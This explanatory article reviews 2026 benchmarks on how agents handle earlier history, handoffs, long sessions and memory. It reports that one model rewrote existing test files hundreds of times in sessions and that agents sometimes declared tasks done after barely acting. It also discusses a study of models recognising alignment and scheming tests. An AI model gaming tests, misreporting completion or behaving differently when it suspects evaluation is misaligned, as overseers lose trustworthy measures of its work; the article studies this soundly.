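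The added items also separated the models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 were 0.4 points apart on the narrow check and 11.6 points apart on the full one. A longer list would lower the scores of two models equally if they were equally reliable on every item, but it can magnify a small difference in reliability. Models that pass 97% and 96% of items would be about 4 points apart on a list of 5 items and 9 points apart on a list of 16.

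Lin and colleagues also selected these three models because they had similar narrow scores. DeepSeek's pass rate across all items was four percentage points higher than Kimi's, so its advantage had to come from items the narrow check left out. The wider gap is good evidence that a test limited to delivery misses real differences between models, but weaker evidence that the models differ in how well they handle history.

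Strict scoring also makes the choice of judge important, because a single failed item can turn a successful run into a failed one. On a subset of the tasks, two other judge models, one from DeepSeek and one from Qwen, agreed on 92.8% of verdicts. In 648 of their 715 disagreements, the DeepSeek judge failed the item and the Qwen judge passed it. A score like 66.2% therefore depends on how strict the judge is, but the ranking of the models barely changed between judges on the 20 tasks that all three had scored.

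### Folding the history into the request

Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) restored history differently in *DuMateBench*, whose 200 tasks come from sessions on DuMate, a commercial agent platform, and cover general office and programming work. They first reconstructed the conversation as the user saw it, without the agent's internal tool calls. They then used Claude Opus 4.8 to help choose a target request and rewrite it as a self-contained instruction. They also restored the files from before the point where they cut the session. If the session later overwrote a file, they recovered the last version from before the cut, and they dropped the task if an essential version was lost. Dropping these tasks may exclude the projects whose files changed most often.

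The two benchmarks differ in how they treat a user's later messages. Suppose the researcher wrote "fix the table", saw the result, and added "keep the medians". Niu and colleagues combine all the messages that refine one request, so their instruction would include both. Lin and colleagues would leave the second message out of the requirements, although it could help them write a checklist item about the medians. The combined instruction therefore leaves the agent less to infer.

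Niu and colleagues also deliberately make the environment unreliable. Some software is missing, the network sometimes fails, and each task has a 30-minute limit. These conditions are realistic, but they mean that a low score may have nothing to do with the project's history. Among 50 failed runs by DuMate's own agent, 24% failed mainly because of the environment and 14% because the agent misunderstood the requirements or the context. For Claude Code, those shares were 6% and 36%.

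Their most relevant experiment varies the clutter in the workspace. Five agents, all using Claude Opus 4.8, worked first with the files as restored and then with added distractors, such as old versions, duplicates and files with conflicting values. At the highest level of clutter, scores fell by 20.1 points for Hermes, 18.5 for Claude Code, 10.5 for OpenCode and 9.5 for OpenClaw, but only 1.7 for DuMate. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the harnesses. The result supports leaving workspaces uncleaned, because tidying them would hide this sensitivity to clutter. However, the added files were artificial, and DuMate's developers may have tuned their agent on similar sessions.

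### What a successor gains from a record of earlier work

Neither benchmark compares agents with and without the earlier history. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) makes this comparison by interrupting one coding agent and having another take over. It uses 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The first agent, which ran on the model Qwen3.6-27B, could be interrupted after its first edit to the source code, after the first test result that followed, and after its first edit in response to a failed test. Only 31 of the tasks reached the third point, so there were 181 handoff points in total.

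The successor always received the original task and the same half-finished files. In one condition it received nothing else. In the others it also received the first agent's full log, a prose summary, or structured notes with fixed fields such as changed files, test results and remaining doubts. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of events, where an event is one model action or one tool result.

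| Successor | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4%, 99 events | 52.5%, 41 events | 51.4%, 53 events | 50.8%, 55 events |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5%, 49 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 39 events |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 34.3%, 175 events | 49.2%, 73 events | 43.6%, 123 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Every form of history saved effort. The full log cut the median number of events by more than half, since the successor no longer had to repeat tests or work out why files had changed. It also made the first prompt about twelve times as long, but the successor needed so few steps that it still read 50% to 59% fewer tokens in total. These figures leave out the work of writing the summaries and notes, so they overstate the savings from both.

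The effect on success was smaller and less certain. The full log helped all three successors, but the gains from summaries and notes were clear only for Devstral. The margins of error are also too narrow, because KC and Budathoki treated the 181 handoff points as independent, although up to three came from the same task.

Summaries helped partly by keeping Devstral from breaking finished work. At 61 of the handoff points, the first agent had already solved the task without knowing it. Devstral left the solution intact in 77.0% of these cases when given only the files, and in 98.4% when it also had a summary. Summaries helped Devstral solve 17 more handoff points overall, but the code was already correct at 13 of them. At the 110 handoff points where work remained, its success rate rose only from 13.6% to 16.4%. An average over all handoff points can therefore make a summary look more useful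 for completing unfinished work than it is.

History was especially useful when the handoff came after a failed test. In those cases, the full log raised Devstral's success rate from 19.4% to 38.7%. The files show what the first agent changed, but not which test had failed or why the agent responded as it did.

Notes can also mislead. KC and Budathoki found that some summaries left out an exact test command, and that some successor agents trusted a mistaken explanation instead of checking the code. In one case only the agent with the full log solved the task, and in another only the agent with structured notes did.

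### Choosing what to pass on

When a full log is too long to pass on, some of it has to be left out. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of shortening the log on six receiving models. Its benchmark, HSC-Bench, mainly compares a recent transcript with a structured state that has the same number of tokens. The transcript is the last part of the history, word for word. The structured state, written by GPT-4.1, lists facts, decisions, completed actions and remaining work from the whole history.

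In 300 evidence-recovery tasks, the receiving agent takes over after another agent has worked in a codebase for ten steps, and must name the files and lines relevant to a reported problem. The score is F1 over lines of code, from 0 to 1. All six models scored 0.114 to 0.162 higher with the structured state, and the best model reached 0.263.

Most of this advantage came from keeping file names that the recent transcript had lost. On average, the structured state retained 93.0% of the relevant files that the first agent had come across, compared with 12.6% for the transcript. A simple program that copied the file names out of the structured state identified files about as well as the six models did, so GPT-4.1 had largely found the right files before the receiver started. The receivers were still much better than the program at finding the right lines.

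The other 739 tasks test whether the receiver continues correctly from what has already happened. For example, a customer's address has been updated, and the receiver should report this without updating it again. These tasks are synthetic, and each has between 8 and 17 criteria. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with five kinds of context:

| What GPT-5.4 received | Average share of criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met |
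|---|---|---|
| Recent transcript | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Summary in prose | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| Structured state | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| The correct final state | 98.3% | 85.3% |

The full history also gave the highest pass rate for each of the other five models, so here the structured state saved space but lost some accuracy. The last row is a ceiling, because the model was told the values it had to report. The full history scored 27 points lower because the model had the information but sometimes failed to work out the current state from it.

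The prose summary did worse than the structured state, whereas the two were about equally useful in KC and Budathoki's experiment. Their coding agents could check the files for anything a summary had left out, but many of Li and colleagues' tasks require a report on earlier events that the receiver can't look up. Some of their summaries were also cut short to fit the token limit. The structured state's lead in average score shrank from 5.4 points to 3.0 among 429 tasks where the summaries were complete and both formats had equal information.

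The task selection also favored the structured state. Li and colleagues removed candidate tasks that GPT-5.4 could handle too well from a short recent excerpt, and those it couldn't handle with the full history. That makes sense for a test of inherited history, but the results don't show how often a recent transcript is enough in ordinary work.

Better records improved the models' reports more than their actions. Across the six models, the share of correct reports of completed actions rose from 77.3% to 87.3%, while the share of runs that kept to the limit of one address update stayed at about 95%. In 19 tasks, both kinds of context stated plainly that the update was complete. Models still repeated it in 2 of 114 runs with the structured state and in none with the transcript. A test of recall would miss these rare errors.

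A strict score can also depend heavily on one criterion. The structured state raised the share of fully successful tasks by 7 to 12 points for all six models. When Li and colleagues also required one field of the report to match the order's status, GPT-5.4's gain fell to 6.1 points, and the other five models did worse with the structured state than with the transcript, by 3.9 to 9.9 points. Most of these losses were within the margin of error, but the five models' earlier gains had disappeared.

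### Whether real history makes a test less obvious

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that real history makes tests harder to recognize. They took real ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to one of the user's messages and had a model write the next reply. They compared GPT-5.2's replies in these replays with its behavior in actual use and in conventional tests.

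In actual use, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment in 0.018% of cases. The rate in the replays was within a factor of 2.6 of that, so at most about 0.05%. In two groups of handcrafted tests for scheming and cheating, it was between 1.2% and 26.8%. When a separate copy of the model was asked to classify complete records, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

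The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of history, because the conventional tests also contained different requests. Many had obvious signs of being tests, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. On the ordinary coding and mathematics benchmarks, real history could not have lowered the rate at which GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test, because the rate was already zero.

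Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats because the agent's actions depend on files and online services. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate tool responses in coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. In one setup, that model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. A GPT-5.4 judge then mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, about as often as it would by guessing. Without these aids, the judge made this mistake in 11.6% of pairs.

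A realistic harness can also make a test more convincing without any real history. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) placed invented coding scenarios inside software that developers normally use, such as Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the test more realistic than a real conversation in 21% of comparisons, up from 9%. For four other models, the gain was only one to three percentage points. To measure what history adds, researchers would have to give a model the same request in the same harness, with and without the real session that led up to it.

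## Running ordinary tasks one after another without a reset

In ordinary use, most of an agent's history is its own work on earlier requests, rather than a project inherited from someone else. Froger and colleagues at Meta measured how this history affects an agent's score. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks and ran each one both in a fresh session and in a long session where the agent had already worked on other tasks. The instructions and graders stayed the same, so the sequential gap, which is the long-session score minus the fresh-session score, shows whether the accumulated history helped or hurt.

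### Keeping every task solvable

GAIA2 tests personal assistants on a simulated phone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. In a session, all the tasks share one user's phone, so some would block others. For example, if one task is to delete a contact and a later one is to write to that person, an agent that does the first correctly can't do the second.

Froger and colleagues used a program to find tasks whose intended changes conflict, and had Claude Code look for conflicts the program had missed. They then ordered the tasks so that a correct solution never blocks a later task. They kept all 160 Search tasks, which ask for information, but only 95 of the 160 Execution tasks, which ask the agent to change something. These 255 tasks form 20 sequences of 4 to 20 tasks. Because the 65 conflicting tasks were left out, these sessions have fewer conflicts than real phone use, where people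 do ask for things that undo earlier work.

Mistakes get no such protection, so an early one can make a later task impossible.

The other benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, consists of software issues from 11 code repositories. The researchers took up to 40 issues from each repository, 420 in total, and ran them in the order of the project's history. Before each task, the harness replaced the code with that issue's starting version and told the agent. The agent kept its conversation and its home directory, where it could save notes and scripts, but not its earlier changes to the code, so a bad fix in one task couldn't break the next. But on GAIA2, part of any drop in score may come from damage to the phone's data.

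Each model attempted every GAIA2 task five times and every SWE-Bench Pro task three times in both conditions, with a context window of 200,000 tokens. Each run of a sequence started with no history from earlier runs, so five runs produced five different histories.

### How a steady average can hide lost reliability

With several runs per task, there are three ways to summarize success. The mean success rate over K runs is avg@K, the share of tasks solved at least once is pass@K, and the share solved every time is pass^K. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks three times each:

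| | Task A | Task B | avg@3 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 67% | 100% | 50% |
| In a session | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 67% | 100% | 0% |

The agent succeeds in four of six attempts in both conditions, so the sequential gap in avg@3 is zero. But it always completes task A when the tasks are run separately, and it completes neither task reliably in a session.

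Sessions can easily produce this pattern because the same task may follow a helpful history in one run and a misleading one in the next. As a result, some attempts at hard tasks can succeed and some attempts at easy ones can fail.

### Scores with and without the history

The table gives results for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, none of which was among the newest models when the study appeared at the end of November 2026. The margins are 95% confidence intervals, calculated by resampling whole sequences.

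| Benchmark and model | avg@K separately | avg@K in a session | Sequential gap (points) | pass^K separately | pass^K in a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 Search, Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 86.2% | −1.4 ± 4.6 | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| GAIA2 Search, GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 92.1% | +1.9 ± 3.0 | 76.2% | 81.2% |
| GAIA2 Search, DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3% | 76.0% | −5.3 ± 3.8 | 58.8% | 42.5% |
| GAIA2 Execution, Opus 4.6 | 83.2% | 80.2% | −3.0 ± 5.3 | 67.4% | 61.1% |
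| GAIA2 Execution, GPT-5.4 | 70.9% | 68.2% | −2.7 ± 4.3 | 47.4% | 33.7% |
| GAIA2 Execution, DeepSeek v4 Pro | 70.1% | 63.8% | −6.3 ± 7.5 | 38.9% | 30.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | 50.2% | −0.8 ± 0.9 | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | 53.6% | −0.2 ± 1.2 | 44.5% | 36.9% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4% | 44.3% | −6.1 ± 2.7 | 41.2% | 30.5% |

DeepSeek lost 5.9 points on average, compared with 1.7 for Opus and 0.3 for GPT-5.4. The three models' scores on separate tasks did not predict this difference, since they were within 3.4 points of one another on SWE-Bench Pro when each task was done in a fresh session.

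The evidence that Opus and GPT-5.4 coped well is strong for SWE-Bench Pro, where the margins of error are about one point. It is weaker for GAIA2 Execution, where the data are consistent with Opus losing as much as eight points. DeepSeek's loss on Execution is also within the margin of error, but it had similar losses in the other two settings, and chance is unlikely to explain all three.

Reliability fell in more of the nine rows than the averages did. The share of tasks solved every time dropped in eight rows, while the share solved at least once never changed by more than 2.6 points. Carrying history over made agents succeed less consistently, but it rarely made a task impossible.

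GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro seems to be the clearest case, with pass^3 falling from 44.5% to 36.9% while its mean barely changed, but its reported session figures are inconsistent. In sessions, GPT-5.4 solved 60.2% of the tasks at least once. If it solved 36.9% all three times and the other 23.3% at most twice, its mean could be no higher than 36.9 + ⅔ × 23.3 = 52.4%, but the reported mean is 53.6%. Perhaps some runs are missing and count as failures only in pass^3. With three complete runs per task, a mean of 53.6% would require a pass^3 of at least 40.4%, so the real fall may be about four points or less. The other rows pass this check, and GPT-5.4 also dropped from 47.4% to 33.7% on GAIA2 Execution.

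### Less work on each task

All three models did less work per task in a session, even when their scores held steady. They produced 20% to 60% fewer output tokens and took 26% to 51% fewer turns, where a turn is one call to the model. On GAIA2 the reduction began with the second task, long before the context window was full.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the models saved effort mainly by exploring less. They opened 24% to 32% fewer files and made their first edit sooner, much as someone who has just fixed three bugs in a codebase doesn't need to look up where the tests are. Opus and GPT-5.4 lost almost no accuracy by doing this.

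DeepSeek cut its output the most, by 60%, and lost six points. Froger and colleagues observed that the model committed early to broad edits and changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 when it worked on the tasks separately. Based on the published shares, it spent about two turns per task on testing in both conditions. But passing a test is poor evidence of a correct fix if the agent has rewritten the test to suit its code.

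Producing fewer output tokens may not make a session cheaper, because the harness resends the accumulated history at every turn. According to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*, an output token costs about five times as much as an input token, and rereading stored input costs a tenth of the normal input price. An agent that carries 100,000 tokens of earlier work through 18 turns, about the number GPT-5.4 took per coding task, rereads 1.8 million tokens. At those ratios, the rereading costs as much as 36,000 output tokens, while GPT-5.4 saved only about 6,000.

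### The script that stopped at 130 contacts

On GAIA2, the models increasingly wrote small Python programs to handle the phone's data. For Opus, the share of tool calls that ran Python rose from 2.1% to 8.9%. These scripts keep long lists out of the context window, and the agent can reuse them because they stay in the home directory.

In one sequence, an agent needed the user's contacts, which the phone returns ten at a time. It wrote a script that fetched one page after another and stopped at 130 records, then reused the script in later tasks. If the address book has 140 entries, the script misses the last ten. The agent can still find a friend near the top of the list, but it may miscount the contacts who live in Stockholm, and nothing in the output shows that records are missing. A safer script would keep fetching until the number of records matches the total that the phone reports.

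Among 1,574 session runs in which a script fetched data page by page, those that checked for completeness succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those with a fixed limit.

This 9.5-point difference doesn't show how much harm the fixed limits did, because the comparison is observational and pools all models and tasks. If DeepSeek wrote most of the scripts with fixed limits and GPT-5.4 most of the careful ones, their different success rates could produce the gap even if the limits had no effect. Hard tasks might also lead agents to write hastier scripts. A direct test would be to save a session just before an agent reuses a faulty script, correct the script in one copy, and continue both.

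### Changing the size of the context window

Froger and colleagues tried both a larger and a smaller context window, and neither solved the problem. A larger window should help if sessions do harm because history gets lost when the window fills up, and a smaller one should help if the harm comes from too much history.

| Window (tokens) | Benchmark | What happened to the history in a session | Sequential gap across the three models (points) |
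|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | GAIA2 | The harness summarized it between 1.6 and 2 times per task | −3.5 to +5.6 |
| 200,000 | GAIA2 | The harness shortened old tool outputs but never summarized the whole history | −6.3 to +1.9 |
| 200,000 | SWE-Bench Pro | The harness summarized it repeatedly, a median of seven times per repository for GPT-5.4 | −6.1 to −0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | SWE-Bench Pro | Nearly all of it stayed, up to about 900,000 tokens | −15.1 to −4.3 |

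The tests suggest three effects that work against each other. One is that long context hurts performance. With the million-token window, the agents kept almost everything in context and did worse than with repeated summaries. GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points below its score when the tasks were run separately, Opus 7.1 below and DeepSeek 15.1 below. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found similar harm in tests without agents or sessions. The performance of five models fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though they could retrieve all the relevant information. Users of Claude models with a million-token window can avoid some of this harm by using an Anthropic setting that compacts the conversation at 200,000 tokens.

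The models' own earlier replies may cause some of the harm. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models' final answers after a dialogue containing their earlier replies with their answers after a fresh start. Of 144 pairings of model and task, 34 succeeded only with the fresh start and 5 only with the full dialogue. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B, which are small and dated, and the tasks didn't involve agents.

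Compaction can also lower scores by losing information. With a 32,000-token window, GAIA2 scores fell by 2 to 12 points even when the tasks ran separately, because the harness now had to summarize within a task. In sessions, two of the three models also produced more output than when the tasks ran separately, because they had to work out again what the summaries had dropped.

The third effect is useful adaptation, the know-how that lets an agent skip work it has already done. Summaries erase some of this know-how. In the SWE-Bench Pro sessions with the 200,000-token window, DeepSeek's output in the two tasks before a summary was 29% of its level when tasks were run separately, and it rose to 46% in the two tasks after. GPT-5.4's rose from 78% to 94%. Success rates didn't clearly change, so at least some of the forgotten material had been saving effort without affecting accuracy.

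Adaptation can also outweigh the other two effects. On GAIA2 Search with the small window, Opus solved 88.4% of tasks when they ran in sessions and 82.8% when they ran separately, a gain of 5.6 points with a margin of 3.2. Scripts saved on disk may be especially useful when the window is too small to hold the raw data.

The gap between an agent's scores in sessions and on separate tasks can narrow even when the agent does worse on both. When the context window shrank to 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek's gap on GAIA2 Execution narrowed from −6.3 to −1.7 points. Its score in sessions fell from 63.8% to 56.7%, but its score on separate tasks fell even further.

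The researchers didn't run either benchmark at all three window sizes, so the evidence for harm from long context comes from coding, and most of the evidence for loss in compaction comes from phone tasks. The best window size for a given agent could differ between coding and phone tasks.

### Why the cause of a loss stays uncertain

The sequential gap measures the combined effect of everything that carries over between tasks. When DeepSeek fails a GAIA2 task in a session, it may have damaged the calendar three tasks earlier, relied on an outdated fact, lost a detail in compaction or put in too little effort. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes, which can also contribute to one another.

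Tasks on which GPT-5.4 did worse in a session than when it did them separately had an average of 33.6 shortened tool outputs, compared with 15.0 for tasks where its result didn't change. The shortening may have caused the failures, but this correlation doesn't establish that, because difficult tasks also generate more tool output, which the harness then has to shorten.

Separating the causes would require changing one thing at a time. Researchers could restore the phone to its correct state before each task while keeping the conversation, which would remove the effect of earlier damage. They could also keep the home directory and clear the conversation, or the reverse. Each sequence also ran in only one order, so the results don't show whether another order would have produced a different gap.

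### Training inside sessions

Froger and colleagues also tested whether training could reduce the loss. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training makes the behavior from successful attempts more likely. Before training, the model, Muse Glimmer-30B, solved 45.8% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks when it did them separately and 25.6% when it did them in sessions.

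One version trained on 9,600 phone tasks, each in a fresh session. The other trained on the same tasks but started from saved sessions that already contained about 100,000 tokens of earlier work, much of it unsuccessful. From there it attempted six tasks in a row. Its reward for each task depended mostly on that task and partly on how well it did on later ones, so leaving useful files behind could increase its reward.

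Neither version practised programming in this training. On SWE-Bench Pro, the version trained on single tasks scored 21.9 points lower in sessions than when it did the tasks separately, while the version trained in sessions scored 6.0 points lower. The session-trained version scored 42.0% in sessions, compared with 24.4% for the version trained on single tasks.

Most of that improvement came from training with a long history rather than from doing six tasks in a row. A control version that started from the same saved sessions but attempted only one task reached 41.3%. Training on six tasks mainly reduced output tokens, by 21% to 41% compared with the control. The model was still less reliable in sessions, where the share of coding tasks it solved every time was 12 points lower than when it did them separately. The experiment covers only one model, so a larger one might benefit less.

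### Short chains of desktop tasks

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joins existing desktop tasks from OSWorld, the benchmark that runs in virtual machines, into 347 chains of two to four tasks. A program checked that each task could still run after the one before it, for example that both start from the same saved snapshot and that the earlier task doesn't close a program the later one needs.

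The agent received each chain in two ways, with all the tasks listed in a single prompt or with the tasks given one by one while the desktop kept its state. The total number of steps allowed was the same in both.

| Model | Chains completed, all at once | Chains completed, one by one | Tasks completed, all at once | Tasks completed, one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 15% | 31% | 49% | 63% |
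| Opus 4.7 | 11% | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 5% | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 2% | 18% | 23% |

The best result was 31% of chains, compared with 63% of tasks. Completing a chain requires success on every task in it, so if GPT 5.5 had an independent 63% chance on each task, it would complete about 26% of these chains. The low completion rate therefore doesn't show by itself that agents struggle to coordinate several tasks.

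Such evidence would require comparing the 63% with the score on the same tasks run separately, which Siu and colleagues didn't do. They show GPT 5.5's published OSWorld score for context, but it covers a different set of tasks, since only 189 of the 361 eligible tasks appear in the chains. *ChainWorld* therefore doesn't measure a sequential gap.

Three of the four models did better when the tasks arrived one by one. Part of this advantage may come from the scoring. When tasks arrived one by one, software graded each as soon as the agent finished it, so later damage didn't count. When they arrived together, they were graded at the end, so an agent that spoiled its first file while working on the third lost credit for it. Seeing all the tasks at once also let the agent divide its steps freely among them, which it couldn't do otherwise. Each model ran each chain only once per condition, so the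 results don't show how much scores vary between runs.

Even without a baseline, Siu and colleagues' results show that the agent failed differently depending on how the tasks arrived. They had a language model classify 320 failed runs. When all the tasks arrived together, 72% of failures were near misses, such as a file with a wrong value in it. When the tasks arrived one by one, 47% were near misses. In another 15%, the agent took at most one action on a later task before declaring it done, compared with 1% when the tasks arrived together. This resembles the falling effort in Froger and colleagues' sessions, except that here the agent sometimes stopped almost completely.

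### Do people string unrelated tasks together?

A critic could object that forty separate tasks in a row aren't a work session, because real requests build on one another and a sensible user starts a new conversation when the subject changes.

However, software often puts unrelated requests into one session. OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that served as the harness for GAIA2, keeps all of a user's direct messages in one session by default, so questions about a flight, a birthday present and a tax form end up in the same conversation. OpenClaw's *Session management* explains that the session continues until the user resets it, and that compaction keeps it within the context window. As recently as spring 2026, OpenClaw started a new session at 4 a.m. every day by default.

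Users also mix unrelated requests in a single session with coding agents. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code lists this "kitchen sink session" as a common mistake and recommends clearing the context between tasks. A test without resets can show how much that advice matters. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.6 scored less than a point lower without resets when it had the 200,000-token window, and seven points lower when it had the million-token one. Those tasks shared a codebase, so mixing completely unrelated work could lower scores more.

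The objection is stronger when it is based on session length. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, examined 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used an agent in JetBrains programming tools. About half contained one user message, a third contained at least three, and only a tenth contained eight or more. Several messages may belong to one task, so a session of 40 issues is far longer than most of these. However, personal assistants that never reset could receive that many requests within days.

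People also switch between kinds of work, which a series of bug reports doesn't reproduce. In the longer sessions, they asked for explanations, plans and reviews as well as fixes. Slinko and colleagues found different patterns in three public collections of sessions and concluded that no single mix of work is realistic for everyone. Benchmark designers should state which users their benchmark represents.

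*ChainWorld* uses Opus 4.7 to reject chains that one person couldn't reasonably have requested. The model rejected only 9 of 389. On a five-point scale of naturalness, the accepted chains averaged 3.4, compared with 4.5 for long desktop requests written by people. Opus 4.7 also gave all the ratings, so they are a rough guide at best.

### Returning to an unfinished task

Real sessions also contain interruptions. A user may ask for a feature, switch to an urgent bug while the feature is half done, and then come back to it. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this with paired runs of 200 programming tasks from 19 Python repositories. Each task arrives in stages, based on the original issue and the reviewers' later comments. The agent either works through the stages in a row or works on four other unfinished tasks from the same repository in between. Every task has its own copy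 of the code, so the interruptions can't overwrite the agent's partial work. The score depends only on the main task.

Interruptions lowered the success rate of all seven agents by 6.0 to 15.0 percentage points, with an average drop of 11.5. Claude Opus 5 fell from 53.5% to 41.5%. GLM-5.3 fell only from 49.0% to 43.0%, which moved it from third place to first. The average drop was 8.1 points when the interrupting tasks involved nearby parts of the code and 14.9 when they involved other parts, although the two groups used different main tasks.

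These losses are larger than most in Froger and colleagues' study, but the models, tasks and harnesses differ, so unfinished work may not be the cause. Repeating the test with the same amount of finished work in between would show whether it is. Chang and colleagues also chose the main tasks partly based on earlier runs, which may have favored tasks sensitive to interruption. Each session allowed at most three extensions for requests that ran out of time, so an interrupted session, with many more requests, could use them up sooner.

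Chang and colleagues removed most of the loss by changing the harness, without any training. They added a component that selects the history relevant to the current task and keeps a short record of each task's requirements, progress and remaining work. With it, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate in interrupted sessions rose from 31.5% to 47.0%, slightly above its uninterrupted score of 46.0%. GLM-5.3's rose from 43.0% to 48.5%, one point below its uninterrupted score.

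This weakens Froger and colleagues' argument that agents must be trained in long sessions to get better at them. They based it on tests that changed how much history the model received, whereas Chang and colleagues changed which history it received. Choosing the right history is easier in *Switch-SWE* because every request names the folder it belongs to. It would be harder on a phone, where all the tasks share the same contacts and calendar. Nobody has yet tried this component on the GAIA2 sessions.

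## Testing whether agents use what they learned in earlier sessions

Froger and colleagues used tasks that an agent could also solve separately, so an agent that remembered nothing could still score well. To test whether an agent uses what it learned in earlier sessions, researchers need tasks that it can't do well without that knowledge.

### Recalling a fact and acting on it

An agent that correctly answers "What is my hotel budget?" may still book a room that is over that budget. The question identifies what to look up. If the user only asks for a room, the agent has to realize that the user once set a budget, find the latest figure and apply it.

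*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 requests that require calling a software tool, such as "book that flight". For each request, the researchers started with a complete tool call whose values all came from past conversations, then had a language model write a request that left those values out. Another model tried to work out the call from the request alone, and the researchers kept the request only if that model failed. Human reviewers judged that 91.3% of a sample needed the history, so an agent could probably still complete some of the requests without it.

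The main score measures how well a model fills in the missing values, from 0 to 100. It was 30.7 with the best search method and 53.8 when the model received the correct memories directly. Shen and colleagues conclude that search is the main bottleneck, but even with the correct memories, the model fell 46 points short of a perfect score. The tests used Qwen2.5 models from 2024, and newer models would probably lose fewer points.

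In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could answer direct questions about stored facts and use the same facts in tasks, such as drafting an email to "my gym". The agents did worse on the tasks. Most of the failed drafts looked complete but left out the fact or contained a placeholder or a wrong value. Only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing information. A high score on recall questions is therefore likely to overstate how well an agent will use its memory in tasks.

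### Building tasks that need the past

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoryArena, a benchmark where each task is a series of subtasks in separate sessions. Information can pass between sessions only through the agent's memory system. In the simplest version, the memory is the full text of all earlier sessions, placed before the next request.

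In one shopping task, the agent first buys the cheapest of several camera bodies, which is a Canon. In the next session, the user asks for the highest-rated lens from a list that includes Canon and Nikon lenses. The request doesn't name the camera, so an agent that has forgotten it may buy a lens that doesn't fit. Human annotators checked which products were compatible and added rules, such as "highest-rated", that leave only one correct choice.

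| Domain | Tasks | Subtasks per task | What a later subtask needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 150 | 6 | The products already bought, which the next one has to fit |
| Group travel | 270 | 5–9 | Other travelers' plans, for example to join one of them for dinner |
| Web search | 256 | 2–16 | The conditions and answers from earlier searches |
| Mathematics | 40 | 2–16 | Earlier steps of a derivation from a research paper |
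| Physics | 20 | 2–12 | Earlier steps of a derivation from a research paper |

For the web searches, He and colleagues removed every question that an agent could answer in a single interaction. They also discarded a series if any search in it depended on information that appeared only later.

### Whether memory systems beat plain history

He et al. tested several memory systems with the same model, GPT-5.1-mini. Mem0 extracts facts from past sessions and retrieves them later. Letta manages an external memory for the agent, and ReasoningBank turns past experience into reusable lessons. Two simpler systems search the raw records, one by keyword and the other by embedding. The table gives the share of tasks completed with each system. The last column is recalculated from the rounded scores so that every task counts equally.

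| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Search | Math | Physics | Average of the five domains | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain history | 1% | 0% | 6% | 26% | 45% | 16% | 5% |
| Letta | 0% | 0% | 16% | 13% | 45% | 15% | 7% |
| Mem0 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 19% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| ReasoningBank | 0% | 0% | 10% | 23% | 25% | 12% | 5% |
| Keyword search | 0% | 0% | 28% | 23% | 45% | 19% | 12% |
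| Embedding search | 0% | 0% | 23% | 32% | 60% | 23% | 11% |

He and colleagues conclude that dedicated memory doesn't consistently beat plain history. Their average supports this, but it gives the 20 physics problems as much weight as the 256 web searches. If every task counts equally, Letta and Mem0 score higher than plain history. The advantage of these two systems comes entirely from web search, where the records are longest (about 122,000 tokens per task). The differences in physics are small in absolute terms, since embedding search solved only three more problems than plain history.

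Memory systems that condense earlier sessions did worse when exact details mattered. No system completed a travel task, so He and colleagues also gave partial credit for each constraint a plan met. Plain history scored 52% on this measure and embedding search 50%, compared with 35% for Letta and 24% for Mem0. Memory systems also took longer. Letta averaged 133 seconds per subtask, compared with 74 for plain history.

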